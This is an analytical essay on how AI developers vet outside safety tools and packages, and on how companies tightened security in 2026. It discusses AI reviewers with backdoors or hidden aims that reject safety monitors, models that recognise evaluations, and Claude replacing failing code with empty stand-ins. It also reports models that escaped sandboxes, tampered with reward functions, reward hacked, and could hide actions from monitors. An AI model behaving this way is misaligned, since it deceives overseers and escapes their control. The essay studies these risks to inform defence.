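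*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons found frequent false alarms and verdicts that changed from one run to the next. A developer can run an AI reviewer several times and investigate if any run raises an alarm, though this will also produce more false alarms.

### Whether that would shorten the wait

Suppose 9.5 requests arrive each week, and an AI system approves four in five and passes the rest to the team that clears ten a week. The team then receives about two requests a week, and the average wait for a human decision falls from two weeks to less than a working day.

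If faster research brings ten times as many requests, passing one in five to a person means 19 a week, and the backlog grows again. To keep up, the AI system would have to pass on no more than about one in ten. AI labour removes the bottleneck only if the share of cases that need a person falls about as fast as the total number of cases rises. A developer could meet that condition by improving its AI reviewer or by telling it to be less cautious.

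Some of the delay comes from waiting for people to make decisions. If a six-week review of the nonprofit's monitor consists of one week of inspection and five weeks of waiting for the cluster engineer, the lawyer and the head of the training run, instant inspection would still leave five weeks. To shorten that wait, the developer would have to let the AI system make some of those decisions or give the people who make them a deadline.

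### Trusting the reviewer

An AI reviewer might have a backdoor or aims of its own, and text in a package might mislead it. How much this matters depends on what the company lets the reviewer decide. A bad reviewer mostly wastes people's time if it only adds warnings to a full human review, but if it can approve packages alone, whoever controls it can decide what enters the training stack.

A company can test the reviewer by mixing planted malicious packages with the real requests. If the reviewer catches all *n* planted packages, the company can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3/*n* of similar attacks. With 300 planted packages, that is fewer than one in a hundred. But the result applies only to attacks like the planted ones, and only if the reviewer treats a test like any other request. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are learning to recognize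 when someone is evaluating them.

The AI reviewer might belong to the same model family as the agents that the nonprofit's monitor would watch. If the reviewer had aims of its own, it could find reasons to reject the monitor or keep requesting more tests. People are less likely to question a rejection than an approval, because a rejection looks like caution. A human should therefore check rejected safety tools as well as approved packages. There will be few enough rejected tools to make this practical.

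### Rewriting a tool instead of importing it

The most impressive published evidence that AI systems could rewrite an outside tool comes from Bun, a program for running JavaScript. Anthropic bought Bun's maker in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust.

The project took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. One copy wrote each piece of code and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong, which is nearly the opposite of SocketAI's approach. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or about 31 cents per line of the original code. Sumner thinks it would have taken three engineers about a year.

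Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has contained the new version of Bun since 17 June, about five weeks after he merged it. Willison (2026) supports this claim, having found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that had not yet appeared as a normal release.

Sumner works for Anthropic, and the conditions were unusually good:

- Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks, written in a third language, so it worked on the new version without translation.
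- Sumner had created Bun and could recognize when a translation had gone wrong. He watched the process for most of the 11 days.
- He had a model that the public could not yet use.

Even so, the team found and fixed 19 new bugs after the translation. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced the parts that did not compile with empty stand-ins. He noticed and changed the instructions. A company that rewrote someone else's package might have nobody who knew the code well enough to notice such a substitution.

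The Bun project is also weaker evidence about security than about speed. Claude's instructions were to keep the program's behaviour the same, and at least one old bug survived the translation. A backdoor could survive the same way. To remove one, the developer would have to write the tool from a description of what it should do, without copying the suspect code, and would then need new tests. Bun also still relies on large outside libraries such as JavaScriptCore, which the team plans to keep.

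A small safety tool avoids some of these problems. If the nonprofit's Python library has 3,000 lines, the developer's AI systems could write a replacement with little effort, and an engineer could read all of it in a day or two. If the developer also trained a new monitor from a trusted base model, as suggested earlier, it would need little more from the nonprofit than a written description of its method and the dataset. The dataset would still need a review. The developer would also have to maintain its own version, without outside users who might find its flaws.

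### What to prepare before a takeoff

Some of these delays are easier to remove while the queue is short. An outside group can start by using fewer dependencies. If a monitor has 40 dependencies and each publishes a new version every month, a developer that reviews every new version will get about nine items a week from this tool alone, which is nearly the full workload of the team that can review ten items a week. If the monitor had four dependencies, the developer would get about one item a week.

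The group can also put as much as possible into formats that contain no code, such as safetensors for weights. It might even replace its trained monitor with a page of written instructions for a model the developer already trusts. The new monitor might work less well, but a reviewer could read the page in minutes. She would still have to look for instructions that created a blind spot.

Reproducible builds would help with provenance. A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source code and tools gets an identical package. The developer can then build the package from the public source and compare it with the published one. This comparison should have exposed the malicious TanStack packages despite their valid provenance records, because the attackers added their code during the build and left the public source unchanged. It would not reveal malicious code that a maintainer had put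 into the public source.

Early approval saves the most time if the group separates the parts that will change from those that will not. A developer could approve the monitor's code now and later check only a new list of warning signs, stored as plain text. The group could also build its evaluation for a framework the developer has already approved, possibly Inspect, so that reviewers have less new code to read, though they would still need to approve the evaluation itself.

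The developer has to prepare as well. A review team that can clear ten items a week should normally receive about eight, though the spare capacity will look wasteful to anyone trying to cut costs. The developer could also reserve some of the team's time for safety tools, so that their review doesn't depend on whether the head of the training run is willing to wait.

An internal sponsor can arrange much of this, but only if she knows about the tool before she needs it. Large institutions can prepare by making agreements with developers. AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared access to data, and it works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under their wider agreements with the British government. A four-person nonprofit is unlikely to get such an agreement, but it could ask one safety researcher at each developer to try an early version on harmless data and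 find out who would have to approve the final version.

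## What developers did in 2025 and 2026 when speed and security conflicted

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could vet them, a problem similar to that of the hypothetical review team that fell six items further behind every week. Its response, and the responses of OpenAI and Meta to security failures that year, give some evidence on whether developers tighten checks under pressure, waive them or let them lapse. Most of these decisions concerned quality or containment, and outside artifacts were only part of the problem, so the decisions are better evidence of how companies behave under pressure than of how well they would inspect an outside package.

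### Anthropic's month without changes

Anthropic uses automated monitors to review every RL environment before and during training. When a monitor flags an environment, a person has to decide whether the flag is right. Anthropic reports that by spring, configuration errors and reward hacks (tricks that earn a model its reward without doing the task) were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, which might teach the model to hide that reasoning.

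In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. The people who had built the environments tested and fixed them, while other teams rebuilt the underlying software and the review process. Environments must now meet an agreed specification. During the freeze, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix, and each had to be fixed and recertified before it could enter another training run. The freeze clearly tightened controls, although Anthropic describes a halt to changes, not to training.

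A freeze helps reviewers because nothing new arrives. The team in the queue example, which clears ten items a week, could work through a backlog of 40 in four weeks. If 16 items a week then started arriving again, the backlog would return to 40 in about seven weeks, so rebuilding the review process probably did more lasting good than the pause.

In some cases human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not explain these mistakes or say whether they happened before the freeze, after it or both. The reviewers may have been in a hurry, or they may have come to distrust the monitors after too many false alarms. Anthropic is setting stricter criteria for dismissing a flag and hopes to make its systems more precise, which suggests that false alarms were at least part of the problem.

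Reviewers of RL environments have less reason to ignore alarms than reviewers of model files. Nearly every alarm on the hypothetical model site was false because malicious files were rare. But if one environment in ten is flawed, about nine in ten alarms would be correct for a monitor with the same error rates as that site's scanner. Anthropic has not published its monitors' error rates.

Fixing problems when they appear may take less work than preventing them, but only if somebody notices them in time. In February, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking in Claude Mythos Preview and went back to an earlier copy of the model, losing only three days of training. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic did not detect a tendency to reward hack until late in training.

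The freeze was largely a quality review. The problems ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks, and they could arise without malicious intent. Anthropic's post also doesn't give the number of environments that came from outside, so the 10% figure can't be used to estimate how often a vendor's product contains something malicious. Still, the same overstretched reviewers would also have to catch deliberate flaws.

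Anthropic tested the effect of such flaws by training a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked infrastructure and tampered with its own reward function. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several public Claude models. All the environments were flawed, so a normal mix with a few flawed ones would presumably have a weaker effect.

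### Moving 150 engineers to security

In early April, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, staff were using far more autonomous agents, and the company kept adding infrastructure. The checks at issue were mostly containment measures, such as limits on which accounts could reach model weights and which machines could send data out.

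Anthropic put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, temporarily moved some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. The work reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems and blocked outbound traffic from computing clusters by default. Each team had to meet exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer, after perhaps two or three months.

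This also tightened security. It would make it harder to steal anything through a malicious package, though the published list of results includes no new rule about which packages to accept.

The effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which Claude models reached real systems from a misconfigured outside test environment. After the incidents, it paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models run. By 31 August, most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review.

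### OpenAI's summer pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The service that supplied approved packages to that environment was a weak point.

OpenAI had warnings before the intrusion. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a cyber evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After a more serious discovery on 5 July, the company took the affected service offline and made repairs. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the events that led to the intrusion began the next day. OpenAI accepts that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

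The decision of 27 June is closest to a lapse. The alert worked and somebody investigated it, but the response did not match what was happening. OpenAI does not mention a deadline or a release date in its account of those days, so the case is weak evidence that commercial pressure caused the mistake. The behaviour may have been hard to recognize because nobody had dealt with that kind before.

Once OpenAI understood the intrusion, it shut down the service that ran code for model training on 20 July, then restored it with heavy restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff reviewed the paused work item by item to decide what could safely resume. RL training on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks, and the largest planned RL run waited longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run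 restarted on 28 August, 39 days after the shutdown, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

OpenAI writes that meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

OpenAI's action plan, published in August, tightens containment. High-risk work loses all internet access except to a service that holds stored copies of web pages. Other research can fetch live pages only with case-by-case approval. Untrusted code runs in virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, behind two independent layers of network controls. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services that could be used to bypass those controls.

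It also plans to define who may pause work after an incident, who may isolate a system and who may approve its return. That could help with waivers, because a particular person would then have to approve any request to restart work early. The plan does not create a similar procedure for requests to admit a package or dataset without the usual checks.

### Restrictions on one valuable model

On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. It paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, although Astra had played no part in the July incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Many tasks were still paused 11 days later.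 On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it considered the safeguards sufficient for release.

This is the best example among these cases of a written rule delaying a valuable product. Anthropic's adoption of its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, under its older policy, was similar. But in both cases, the company itself judged whether its model had reached the threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough.

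OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives unusually exact figures for the effect of the restrictions. In the following week, the number of graphics processors (the chips that do most AI computing) allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the processors in the RL work that OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

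A pause on one model therefore causes a smaller loss than its length suggests, because researchers use the chips for other work. These numbers still understate the loss, since the researchers would presumably have preferred to use the chips for Astra.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, just over three weeks after OpenAI's largest RL run had resumed, a model in training gained access to the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI paused its frontier training and tested its containment by having teams of AI agents try to break out. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

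Much of what the agents attacked was outside software, so their work amounted to a review of it. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source components it uses and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the underlying error since February, but nobody had realized the error was a security problem, and the project had not released a new version.

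Ordinary package checks were unlikely to catch this flaw. The latest release of Brotli still contained it, and scanners that look for known vulnerabilities could not detect it because there was no public record of it. An engineer who compared the release with the current source might have noticed the change, but would have had to work out that it mattered for security.

The exercise also exposed gaps in the fixes OpenAI had made after July. OpenAI had cut many of the connections through which a model might reach the internet, but kept some for logging, performance measurements and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. The remaining connections were in effect exceptions to the rule against internet access,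 and a developer that grants waivers for good reasons could be left with similar vulnerabilities.

OpenAI has since made this kind of testing part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training can proceed, according to its statement in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026). Its frontier models now train on a stored copy of the web. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that this restriction will stay until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but that OpenAI did not explain what those safeguards would be. Without stated criteria, outsiders will not be able to tell whether OpenAI later relaxes the restriction because safeguards have improved or because competition has increased.

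InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an earlier warning by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would essentially mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI reduced the burden by disconnecting the models instead of the data centres. An anonymous security engineer at the company had explained in September that even this was hard because training draws on many tools and resources, and thousands of researchers build and change the environments.

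### Mercor and its customers

Mercor, the data supplier that attackers breached through LiteLLM in March 2026, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. The attackers claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code. Unconfirmed reports suggested they might have obtained some customers' datasets and details of secret projects.

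Each developer had to decide whether to keep using Mercor before anyone knew how far the attackers had got. They had a strong reason to continue, because they could not have replaced its network of experts quickly. Mercor's annualized revenue had also risen from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025, a sign of how much they were buying.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but did not pause its projects, and Anthropic did not comment publicly, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that on 23 April, at least 19 days into the pause, Meta's work with Mercor was still on hold and its investigation continued. By then Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits.

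Meta's decision tightened security. OpenAI's decision would count as a waiver if its own rules required it to stop using a supplier after a breach, but outsiders cannot tell whether the rules required that.

There is a case for each choice. OpenAI could not have recovered data that thieves had already copied, so a pause in April would have protected only new material. But an attacker who can copy a supplier's data may also be able to change it. Nolan and The Next Web describe theft and do not report that anyone altered a dataset. Still, the possibility would be a good reason for a customer to set aside recent deliveries until investigators had ruled out tampering, which it could do without cancelling the contract.

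### Why no waivers appear

The table lists the decisions in these accounts.

| Decision | What prompted it | How long | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags | Not explained | Not published | Lapse |
| Anthropic froze changes to RL environments | Environments arrived faster than it could vet them | About a month | Tightening |
| Anthropic moved engineers to security | Exposure grew faster than defences | Two or three months for most teams | Tightening |
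| Anthropic paused higher-risk RL environments | Incidents disclosed in July | Several weeks, longer for some | Tightening |
| OpenAI let a flagged evaluation continue | An alert on 27 June | Eight days, until the next alert | Closest to a lapse |
| OpenAI paused RL on models intended for release | The Hugging Face intrusion | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Tightening |
| OpenAI restricted work on Astra | Possible Critical cyber capability | At least 11 days for many tasks | Tightening |
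| OpenAI paused frontier training | A model reached the internet | 11 days | Tightening |
| Meta stopped work with Mercor | The Mercor breach | At least 19 days | Tightening |
| OpenAI continued work with Mercor | The Mercor breach | No pause | Unclear |

Seven of the ten decisions tightened security, and none is a confirmed waiver. The public record would look roughly the same whether or not waivers were common, because a company has good reason to announce that it paused training after a public embarrassment, but little reason to announce that its head of training let in an unchecked dataset. Lapses become public mainly when something goes wrong or when a company volunteers them, as Anthropic did with the dismissed flags.

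Almost all the details come from the companies themselves. The main exception is a pilot review by the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research. The Straits Times reports that the reviewers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

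Most of the pauses also followed an incident, when a delay is easiest to defend. Anthropic's April decisions are more informative because the company made them months before it disclosed its July incidents. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra are useful for the same reason, though they came less than three weeks after the company discovered its part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

None of this happened during a full takeoff. If research moved ten times faster than it does today, an 11-day pause would delay almost four months of progress at today's pace. Pauses could also become harder to work around. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work, and the September pause covered the company's internal use of its frontier models as well as their training. A similar pause would stop much of the work at a company that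 relied on those models for most of its research.

### How the four predictions fare

The companies tightened security only partly for the reasons Aschenbrenner and Dean gave. Anthropic's concern in April about well-resourced attackers fits their argument about theft, but most of the later measures were responses to what the companies' own models had done. The companies adopted them without a government order, whereas Aschenbrenner expected the state to provide the decisive push. The measures also fall well short of RAND's SL5. They restrict what code can reach once it is inside, but none limits a developer to software from extremely reliable sources.

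These events are also consistent with Greenblatt's prediction that companies would accept short delays and refuse long ones. None of the pauses in frontier training described here is known to have lasted more than about six weeks, and many of the companies' other projects continued. Axios observed at the end of August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. A harder test would be a delay of several months while a rival caught up.

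These cases do not provide that test, partly because the two companies slowed down at about the same time. OpenAI paused RL training the same summer that Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments. InfoCom reports that Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own restrictions in October. If both leaders lose two weeks, neither falls behind the other. Adler's doubts were about a company that acts alone, and so are the clauses that let developers relax their rules when a competitor has weaker ones.

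Some of the evidence supports Hobbhahn's case for automated review. Anthropic's monitors were sometimes right when the people checking them were wrong, and OpenAI's agents found flaws in widely used software within an 11-day pause. But human review remained a bottleneck at Anthropic because people still had to judge every flag, and some flawed environments got past both the monitors and the reviewers. On this evidence, a developer might reasonably start by letting automated monitors block an environment until it is fixed but leaving the decision to admit it to people, since a wrong rejection delays some training while a wrong approval can change the model.

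The evidence on uneven review is mixed. When OpenAI moved its research into more secure environments, it gave safety and alignment work priority, and at Anthropic some high-risk training environments waited longest. A company that always put capabilities first would be expected to do the opposite. However, OpenAI was prioritizing its own safety work, and its researchers already had sponsors, computing power and a place in the company's plans. None of these accounts reports how long an outside safety tool waited.

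Anthropic paused outside evaluators' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and paused its own only briefly. It has resumed the outside evaluations under new conditions. Anyone who tests an unreleased model with reduced cyber safeguards must now check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. They should also run a monitor that can end the test, and have the model try to escape under close supervision. Anthropic has good reason to ask for this, since the incidents it disclosed in July happened in an outside company's environment.

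A large evaluation company can build such a sandbox once and use it for every customer. If the four-person nonprofit wanted to offer a cyber evaluation alongside its monitor, building and supervising the sandbox might take more work than writing the test. The nonprofit would probably do better to have Anthropic, or a larger evaluator that already meets the conditions, run the test.
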